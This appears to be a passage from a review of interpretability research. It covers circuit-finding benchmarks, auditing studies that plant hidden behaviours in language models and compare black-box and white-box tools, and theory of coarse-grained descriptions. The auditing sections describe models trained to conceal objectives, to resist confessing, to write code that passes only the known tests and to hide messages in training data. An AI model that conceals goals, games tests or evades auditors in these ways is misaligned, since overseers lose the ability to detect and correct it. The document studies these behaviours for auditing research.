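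| Where the method looks | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Answer position, Llama 3.1 | Carried one, Gemma 2 | Carried one, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected single activations | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| All activations at that point | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

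Distributed alignment search was usually the best, as expected, because it learns its directions by maximising this kind of score. SAE latents did no better than single activations, which is more surprising because the activations here are entries in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

Nobody built these variables into the models, however, so the low scores for addition have two possible explanations. The models may not carry a one at all, or they may store the carry in a form that linear methods miss. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes substantial gains from using non-linear maps to find variables. That fits the second explanation, but Sutter and colleagues' results with random networks mean that the same maps also need to be tried on untrained models. The competition's most effective entries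 for finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

### Does success carry over to trained networks?

Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that their planted networks behave like ordinary ones. The two kinds of network have similarly distributed weights. On 11 tasks, when the components that ACDC rejected were removed, the planted networks' accuracy changed more like that of ordinary networks than that of compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues call the collection a worst-case test because a method that can't find the circuit in such a small network won't find one in a large language model.

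That inference isn't entirely safe, because a method can also fail for reasons specific to the planted networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that these networks had very small gradients, perhaps because the team had trained them until every swap gave the right result. The small gradients may explain why subnetwork probing and ordinary attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, did badly. Attribution patching did well on the ordinary language models in the benchmark.

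A method's success is even harder to generalise. Each planted network performs one task, and its training penalises any second mechanism, so there is only one circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in networks that had learned XOR in the ordinary way. A method could reliably find the only circuit in a network and still give an arbitrary answer when there are dozens. There is also some doubt about the planted answer, because setting components outside the circuit to zero affected the output, though this may only mean that they supply a constant on which the rest of the network relies.

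Gupta and colleagues propose planting many circuits in each network and assigning variables to directions instead of whole components. This would introduce some of the component sharing found in language models and allow tests of SAEs, which they left out because their original networks had too few features. Researchers can also train a known behaviour into a full-size language model, as they do to test auditors, but they still don't know the mechanism that produces it.

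*Tracr* offers a way to test an explanation of part of a trained network without already knowing how that part works. An investigator can write her explanation as a program, compile it and substitute it for the original part. If the network then behaves differently, her explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it behaves the same on every input she tries, her program can perform the same function on those inputs, though the original part may work differently.

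## Does access to the internals help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Auditors of a language model usually want to know whether it does something its makers didn't intend or won't admit, which is a narrower question than how it works. Researchers can test auditors by training a behaviour into a model without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can compare auditors who may only question the model with auditors who may also examine its internals.

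### From human teams to an automated investigator

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to please the reward model, the program that scores replies during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different levels of access looked for the objective and three found it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques in the exercise, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). So auditors can find a concealed objective, but four teams with several techniques are too few to show how much access to the internals contributed, and the same teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

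Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and others made the game repeatable by replacing the teams with automated agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one model to many, using an investigator agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They fine-tuned (trained further) copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of discreet replies alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. These combinations make 56 models.

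The investigator could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. It did 16 runs on each model with each configuration.

Some of the extra tools were black-box methods that go beyond ordinary chat. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of these also came in an assisted version, in which another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the results. Petri, a separate auditing program, supplied transcripts of its own conversations with the model. These are some of the success rates over all 56 models:

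| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one unassisted black-box method | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it replies. The other white-box tools included SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to activations from an earlier layer to show which words they already make more likely.

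The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained. On models taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models taught with conversations and given the same weaker training. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

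The success of assisted text completion also depended on how the models were trained. Auditors using it found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, but in an average of only about 31% of runs on the others. Models trained on documents may be especially likely to reproduce them when given raw text to continue. For conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The lead of the black-box tools therefore comes mostly from the document-trained models.

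### Why evidence doesn't always help

SAEs made a large difference in one case, where models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On the document-trained version with the weaker training against confession, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The active latents concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the investigator succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and with assisted prefilling or text completion (15 runs each).

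In other cases, a tool produced relevant evidence but the investigator still failed to find the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. While developing their tools, they used a quick test of whether the outputs were informative about the hidden behaviour, but they found that tools that did well on this test did not always help the investigator.

The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often began the model's reply with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

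Tools could also distract the investigator. With Petri's transcripts, it recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it recognised models that secretly put animal welfare first in only 37 runs, down from 60. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. Steering models towards honesty caused a similar problem by making them confess to faults they didn't have.

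Even a relevant clue may not lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also misread clues from Petri, which isn't a white-box tool. Petri's summaries explicitly described a model that became more and more excited as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

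These success rates therefore depend on the tool, its user and how much help the user gets. Assistance raised the success rates of the three black-box methods from about 35% to between 52% and 58%, a bigger improvement than the white-box tools produced on any group of models. The white-box tools had help too, because the researchers filtered the SAE and oracle outputs to make them easier to use, but nobody knows how well these tools would do with equally effective assistance.

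### Better questions or internal evidence?

An auditor who finds a secret with a white-box tool might have found it by asking better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. To show that internal evidence helped, a researcher has to compare it with the best questioning available, not just with a direct question that the model has learned to refuse.

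Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another follows an instruction in its prompt that is written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model, which was told what kind of secret to look for and given a single exchange and the output of one method.

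On direct requests for the secret, prefilling and user sampling each raised the auditor's success above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box methods also helped with these two secrets, but less. No method worked well for the secret word. On ordinary prompts, where the model's reply already gave some clues, the logit lens and SAEs usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same readings from the model before fine-tuning mostly didn't help, which suggests that the useful information came from what the model had learned during fine-tuning.

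Cywiński and colleagues say the results on direct requests are weaker because a model can refuse without using its secret. The secret may then be absent from the activations, even though it is still in the weights. Prefilling avoids this because it forces the model to begin an answer. But an auditor can use it only if she can write part of the model's reply, which isn't possible in ordinary chat.

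### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues controlled the confounder by using training to determine what questioning could reveal. They fine-tuned 720 small language models, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and eight other fields. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten fields. Some models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some were not trained to explain their decisions. An agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

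Their reasoning starts from a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let *D* be the answered queries, *V* the explanation that the model gives when asked, *W* the tool's output and *Y* the model's decision on a new input *X*. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

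The quantity *I* is the extra information that *W* gives about the decision to someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. If the explanation contains the full true rule, *V* and *X* determine the decision, so *I* is zero and no tool can help. If *I* is 0.02 nats (the unit for information measured with natural logarithms), a tool can add at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points.

These were the average accuracies:

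| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

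When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked best. When they were false or missing, gradients and relevance patching added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box methods added almost nothing. Here a gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if its representation of a field changed slightly. Relevance patching (RelP) also scores how much each field contributes to the decision.

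The advantage was largest when the agent had seen very few decisions. With three examples, RelP led by about 10 points when explanations were false or missing. Suppose one of ten yes-or-no fields determines the answer and the other nine vary at random. After three examples, about one wrong field on average will still match every answer by chance, so a tool that identifies the right field is useful. After ten examples, a false match is very unlikely.

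The limit applies only to the best possible predictor, however. A real agent can benefit from a tool that adds no information if the tool helps it notice a pattern in the answers it already has. RelP may have helped in this way. In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, a program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers reached 78.5% accuracy on models with false explanations, compared with RelP's 78.7%. The program did not use the models' internals, though it relied on the correct assumption that the rule was a tree. RelP's gain in accuracy is therefore not clear evidence that access to the internals was necessary.

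The evidence that access to the internals helps is stronger for identifying the fields in the rule. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. For models without explanation training, the score was 78% with RelP, 68% for the vote and 62% for an agent given only the ten decisions. To find the full rule, the agent also has to work out the thresholds and how the fields combine.

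### Why other readings failed

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depend on, using five of the fields in the car problem. For the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the field was in the rule explained only another 2%. A field like colour could therefore get a high score whether or not the model used it. For RelP, the identity of the field explained 3% of the variation, and whether it was in the rule explained another 56%.

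A model has to represent all ten fields to read its input, but the rule uses at most four. Like probes, the logit lens mostly detects what the model represents, while gradients measure how each field affects the decision. SAE latents did poorly even when the researchers selected them by gradient. The autoencoders came from a public collection made for the original model, so the features that mattered after fine-tuning may have had no latents of their own.

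These results probably aren't mainly due to an unskilled auditor, because the scores are already weak before any agent uses them. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. It tried 78 variants, including some with SAE features and attention weights. The best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than the auditor with RelP, and the agent found no new source of useful information.

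### When queries are enough

Auditors may not need the internals if a model has few inputs and they can query it freely. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup by 1 on the log-odds scale, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. The others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden step at an arbitrary value of an input such as age.

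GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, audited each of the 32 models three times by running code that could only request predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on models that had one. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the reports that failed described real irregularities that were small or affected few patients. However, 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. A script they wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions had also named these three kinds.

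The comparison with white-box access covered only two of the neural networks. With access to their weights, GPT-6 Astra wrote simplified models that explained 95.1% of the variance in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison tests how well an auditor can describe a network, not whether the weights help it find a flaw.

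Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), provides better evidence on that point. One simulated network had learned from records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. It also recovered planted relationships from other networks of up to 38,401 weights, in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 without. It could run calculations in both conditions. When it had to read the weights as text without calculating, it did well on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. It needed the weights to repair a network, but repair was the task it did worst.

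These models suit a black-box auditor because they take at most 25 inputs and return an exact number for any query. A language model accepts far more inputs and may show a behaviour only in rare circumstances. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models inserts hidden messages only when its input indicates that it is generating training data for other models. Finding this behaviour by questioning alone is more like opening Moore's combination lock, and internal evidence could help auditors choose what to try.

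### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in the activations even when the conversation is about something else. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the secret-word and secret-gender models only on examples related to those secrets. The white-box methods were unrealistically effective at finding the word. They then retrained both kinds of model with ten times as much unrelated conversation added.

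Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects a tool's ability to find a model's quirks. They used seven methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often under every method, so differences in how easily a tool found the quirk were unlikely to be due to how strongly the models showed it.

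The differences were large and varied across quirks and tools. Models whose makers had worked the quirk into an ordinary stage of training, instead of adding it afterwards, were among the hardest to read. Models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model with it were also hard to read, and activation oracles identified the quirk in them 16% of the time, compared with 41% in models trained directly. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, a milder version of Cywiński and colleagues' remedy, was unreliable. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder for the oracles to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four.

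Planted behaviours can also be unusually hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, which a model with a natural fault may not do. Tests on planted behaviours could therefore overstate or understate how well auditors would find natural faults. White-box tools probably look better in these tests than they would in many real audits, because Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results by comparing a model with its version from before the quirk was added. Auditors don't have such a version for many deployed models.

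### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, searched for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting it. They investigated what they found by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that calls `randomNum(10, 2)`. The program returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named `max` and `min`. When the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, the number of wrong replies fell from 26 out of 30 to 1, so the names had misled the model.

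The researchers turned many such experiments into a test for auditors. An agent sees a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In the true cases, the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and in the false cases by at most 15. Some agents could also consult SAEs, activation oracles or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

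None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for agents built on language models from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were related. The written descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour.

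Finding a planted secret is different because an auditor can look for an idea that has no obvious reason to be there. If "gold" keeps appearing in readings from a conversation about something else, it is a good guess for the secret word. In the program example, the auditor can see `max` and `min` and has to decide whether they caused the mistake. The test doesn't measure whether a tool could have suggested the parameter names, because the proposed edit already points to them.

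A failure like this one does not show that the information is absent. An auditor who has the weights could always run the model on the edited prompt. In the same *Pando* models, the logit lens missed the fields that mattered, but RelP identified many of them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information to establish causes, that current tools may fail to extract the information that is there, or that agents may need more help using the tools.

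The agents could read activations but not change anything, because changing the prompt would have given the answer directly. This rule was necessary for the test, but it also excluded interventions, the usual way to find out what a model uses. Gradients are a borderline case, since they estimate the effect of a small change without making it. Testing gradients on these natural behaviours would help separate two of the explanations. If gradients improved the predictions, the three tools must have missed information available inside the model.

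## When does a coarser description explain more than a finer one?

Auditors who could read a language model's activations often did no better than auditors who could only question it. Their tools may have been inadequate, but a coarse description could explain more than a fine one even with perfect tools, for three reasons. Most of a system's parameters may hardly affect what it does, many differences between its states may be irrelevant to its future, and merging states may make effects follow more reliably from causes.

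### Parameters that barely matter

Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances, which decay at rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and a detector measures only the total:

$$y(t) = e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}.$$

These are the totals for three pairs of similar rates:

| Decay rates | Total at time 1 | Total at time 2 | Total at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.20 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
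| 1.08 and 1.26 | 0.623 | 0.196 | 0.062 |
| 1.06 and 1.12 | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.076 |

Raising both rates noticeably lowers the total (second row), but raising one and lowering the other hardly changes it because the two changes offset each other (third row).

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly each combination of parameters affects the predictions. If the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, its entries are

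$$g_{\mu\nu} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \frac{\partial y(t_i)}{\partial \theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial y(t_i)}{\partial \theta_\nu}.$$

For rates of 1 and 1.2 and measurements at times 1, 2 and 3, this gives

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 0.231 & 0.172 \\ 0.172 & 0.130 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about $0.36/\sigma^2$ and $0.0013/\sigma^2$. The large eigenvalue belongs to changes that raise both rates, and the small one to changes that raise one and lower the other. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, call such combinations stiff and sloppy, respectively.

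The standard error of a fitted combination is roughly one over the square root of its eigenvalue. With $\sigma$ = 0.01, that is 0.017 for the stiff combination and 0.28 for the sloppy one. The true rates are only 0.2 apart, so an investigator can't tell from the data that there are two rates. A model with a single rate, $2e^{-1.09t}$, matches all three totals to within 0.004. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that simpler models like this one lie at the edges of the set of predictions that the full model can make. Setting two parameters equal, for example, or letting one go to infinity produces such a model.

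A model is sloppy if its eigenvalues spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 models of biological systems in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007) and found that all were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. One of the models describes how cells respond to growth factors. Some of the same researchers had earlier fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points, which left each parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made usefully precise predictions about interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

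Measuring the parts one by one can give worse predictions than fitting a model to the whole. If a physicist measured each decay rate separately with a standard error of 0.1, her prediction for the total at time 1 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Fitting both rates to the totals leaves the rates more uncertain, but the error in that prediction is at most 0.01. In the growth-factor model, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that a single imprecise parameter could make the predictions useless.

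Sloppiness also depends on what the investigator measures. *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016) shows that measuring a sum of exponentials at different times changes which parameters look unimportant. At time 20, the model with two rates predicts three times as much remaining material as the model with one. Expressing a rate in different units also changes the eigenvalues, so researchers often use the logarithms of the parameters. Sloppy parameters can still be identifiable, as the title of *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) indicates. Precise enough totals would determine both decay rates, but not which substance has which rate, much as 64-bit outputs allowed cryptographers to recover weights.

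### Stiff directions in neural networks

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) calculated the Fisher information matrix of an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, trained until it labelled every training image correctly. Only a handful of directions in parameter space were stiff, meaning that small changes along them had a large effect on the classifier's output. There were about as many stiff directions as the ten image classes. The other eigenvalues fell gradually towards zero, with no clear gap between the directions that matter and those that don't.

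This doesn't mean that an engineer could remove most of the network, because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, soft directions usually don't line up with a system's components. A network of genes in the fly embryo is sloppy, but the fly still needs those genes. In the decay example, changing one combination of rates hardly affects the total, but removing either substance roughly halves it.

Different networks also make similar predictions as they learn. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) found this for networks with many architectures and training methods. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50 dimensions preserve 98% of the differences between the predictions, although the networks have 0.6 million to 50 million weights. Mao and colleagues attribute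 this to the task rather than the networks, which can fit even random labels. In real images, text and sounds, a few patterns account for most of the variation.

They also found that purely linear networks follow a similar path during training, although these networks can't fit the images perfectly. A few dimensions can therefore describe how predictions develop in networks with very different mechanisms. This makes the coarse description good for predicting what a new network will learn, but poor for finding out how it works.

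### Different circuits with the same rhythm

The same problem arises in nerve circuits. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a rhythm-generating circuit in crustaceans, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. They found that very different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable activity. Bauer and colleagues analysed a similar model with 20 parameters. Its eigenvalues spanned a factor of about $10^{10}$, so some combinations of parameters had to change 100,000 times as much as others to have the same effect on the rhythm.

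Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can show that real circuits vary this much. Simulations alone can't show this, since animals may use only a small part of the range that would work. But they are enough to show that a physiologist can't infer synaptic strengths from the rhythm.

She may be able to infer more by disturbing the circuit. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into cells, which shifts the timing of the rhythm and can reveal connection strengths. Interventions would also distinguish the two decay models. If someone removed one of the substances at the start, the amount left at time 1 would be 0.37 or 0.30, depending on which one, but the one-rate model predicts 0.34 in both cases. So a coarse model may be the best choice for predicting the system's ordinary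 behaviour and still give the wrong answer when one part changes.

### The states that prediction requires

Sloppy models have no natural cutoff, so an investigator has to decide how much error to accept. In the late 1980s, the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young defined a description that discards detail without making predictions any worse. They grouped two pasts together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

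$$u \sim v \iff P(\text{future} \mid u) = P(\text{future} \mid v).$$

Each group is a causal state. Causal states extend Myhill–Nerode states to random processes, and they are the smallest set of states sufficient for the best possible prediction. Despite the name, an observer can define them without intervening.

Consider a source that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. Someone who knows this rule but starts listening at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the source is. Her belief state is the probability that she gives to each position:

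| Heard so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it, so the observer has to distinguish them to predict well later. Once she is certain of the position, only three states remain, the causal states that recur for as long as the source runs.

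### Belief states in a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol learns belief states. The training data came from Mess3, a process with three hidden states that outputs A, B or C. Each belief state is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

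The researchers then used linear regression to predict these points from the 64 activations of the transformer's final layer. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, and the match improved as training went on. The match also held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it couldn't have produced the fractal from just any set of activations.

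A second process produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the corresponding points from the transformer, whereas next-symbol predictions explained 31%. For this process, the regression worked only when it used the activations of all the layers together. This makes sense because the final layer only has to encode the next-symbol prediction and can discard the rest.

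Shai and colleagues mention two follow-ups. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore tends to produce the geometry even though the task doesn't require it.

This is good evidence that the networks keep the distinctions needed for prediction, including some that the next symbol doesn't depend on, but it doesn't show how they update their beliefs. The regression is a probe, and Shai and colleagues say they didn't directly test whether the networks use the representation for this purpose.

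The states needed for prediction can also outnumber the states of the mechanism that generates the data. Mess3 has three hidden states, but an observer who never sees them needs infinitely many belief states to predict its output perfectly. Shai and colleagues expect that representing the belief states for natural language would take more dimensions than a transformer layer has activations. If so, a language model can represent them only in compressed form, and an investigator would have no lossless description to find and would also have to work out which distinctions are lost in the compression.

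### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made a stronger claim, that a coarse description can contain more causal information than the fine description it summarises. They called this causal emergence. Their measure is effective information, which is the mutual information between interventions and their effects when the experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often. If $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, then

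$$\mathrm{EI} = H(\text{effect}) - H(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause}).$$

The first term is large if different causes lead to different effects, and the second is the average uncertainty about the effect once the cause is known.

Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C, it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3. From D, it always stays in D. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so the first term is 2 bits. The remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, for three of the four causes and zero for D. The effective information is therefore

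$$2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\times 1.58 = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Merging A, B and C into one state gives a system with two states. Each always leads back to itself, so no uncertainty remains, and the effective information is 1 bit.

The objection is that the experimenter has changed her interventions as well as her description. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) defines a coarse intervention as an average over fine ones, so setting the merged state half the time means setting A, B and C a sixth of the time each. If she uses the same proportions with the four-state description, it also has 1 bit. If she instead sets each of the four original states a quarter of the time, both descriptions have 0.81 bits, so the whole gain comes from the change in proportions. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that Scott Aaronson similarly objected that mutual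 information is no higher at the coarse level when the states occur with their observed frequencies.

Hoel's side replies that mutual information at observed frequencies doesn't measure causation, because what usually happens can differ from what would happen under an intervention. They also argue that the result doesn't depend on effective information. *Consilience in Causation* tested more than a dozen measures of causation and found that all of them could increase at a coarser level.

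Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges the criticism of uniform interventions and replaces effective information with measures of how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. One version amounts to dividing effective information by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states. In the example, this gives 0.41 before merging and 1 after. If the experimenter uses the matching proportions for the four states, it gives 0.5 and 1, so the gain now depends on dividing by the size of the description rather than on changing the interventions. The gain shows that the merged description is less noisy for its size, which is a weaker claim than that it contains more information about what will happen.

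The distinction matters when merging states loses information that helps predict the next state. Suppose that A, B and C each stay where they are with probability 0.6 and move to each of the other two with probability 0.2. Someone who knows the exact state can predict the next one correctly 60% of the time, but someone who knows only that it is one of the three will be right a third of the time. With uniform interventions, effective information is still higher for the merged description (1 bit) than for the four-state one (0.97 bits). Matching interventions reverse the order, giving 1.11 bits for the four-state description and 1 bit for the merged one.

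In the original example, A, B and C have identical futures and so form a single causal state. This is a better reason to merge them than the extra fifth of a bit, and it is sufficient on its own. When the futures differ, merging states loses information about what happens next, and effective information may not reflect that loss. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that also requires the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a chosen accuracy. This limits the loss, but the investigator still has to choose the accuracy.

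### Working at several levels

Hoel's revised theory assesses what each level adds along a path from fine to coarse descriptions, and no longer seeks a single best level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes a more practical case for studying several levels. It recommends that researchers organise their work by Marr's three levels, say which level each claim concerns, and use findings at one level to narrow the possibilities at the others.

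One of their arguments is that some patterns are invisible at a fine level. They say nobody could discover the rules of flocking by studying a single bird. But one of these rules is that each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours, which describes what an individual does. An observer could find this rule by tracking individual birds along with their neighbours. So the example supports recording many parts together more than it supports a coarse description.

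He, Achterberg and colleagues thought in 2024 that interpretability researchers had concentrated on the bottom level of description and neglected the top one. Their main case is deception. At the top level, researchers have to define what counts as lying and find out when a model does it. At the middle level, they ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive. At the bottom level, they ask which components carry out the algorithm.

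Researchers could apply all the methods to the same behaviour in the same model, with predictions that connect them. Suppose a model denies having seen a password that was in its instructions. It may have failed to retain the password, or it may be withholding it. Behavioural tests could show which questions and instructions produce the denial. If the model is withholding the password because of an instruction to keep it secret, researchers might be able to read the password from the activations, and changing the representation of that instruction should make the model reveal it. They could then look for the units or attention heads that carry the instruction. If the intervention fails, they would have to revise their account of the algorithm or check whether they changed the right representation.

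*Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation* (Dean, 2017) proposes a way to score descriptions at a level between single neurons and behaviour. Dean would divide an animal's nervous system into modules and model each one with a small network. The score combines the error in predicting the whole system's recorded activity, the error in predicting activity where modules connect, and a penalty for complexity. This would require a wiring diagram, recordings from every neuron and synchronised video of the animal. Anyone with white-box access to an artificial network can obtain the equivalent data.

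The weight Dean gives to complexity would partly determine how coarse the best description is, so the score alone can't settle how coarse a description should be. With an artificial network, researchers could also include in the score a description's error in predicting the effects of interventions. This would count against descriptions that fit only ordinary behaviour, such as the one-rate model of the two radioactive substances.
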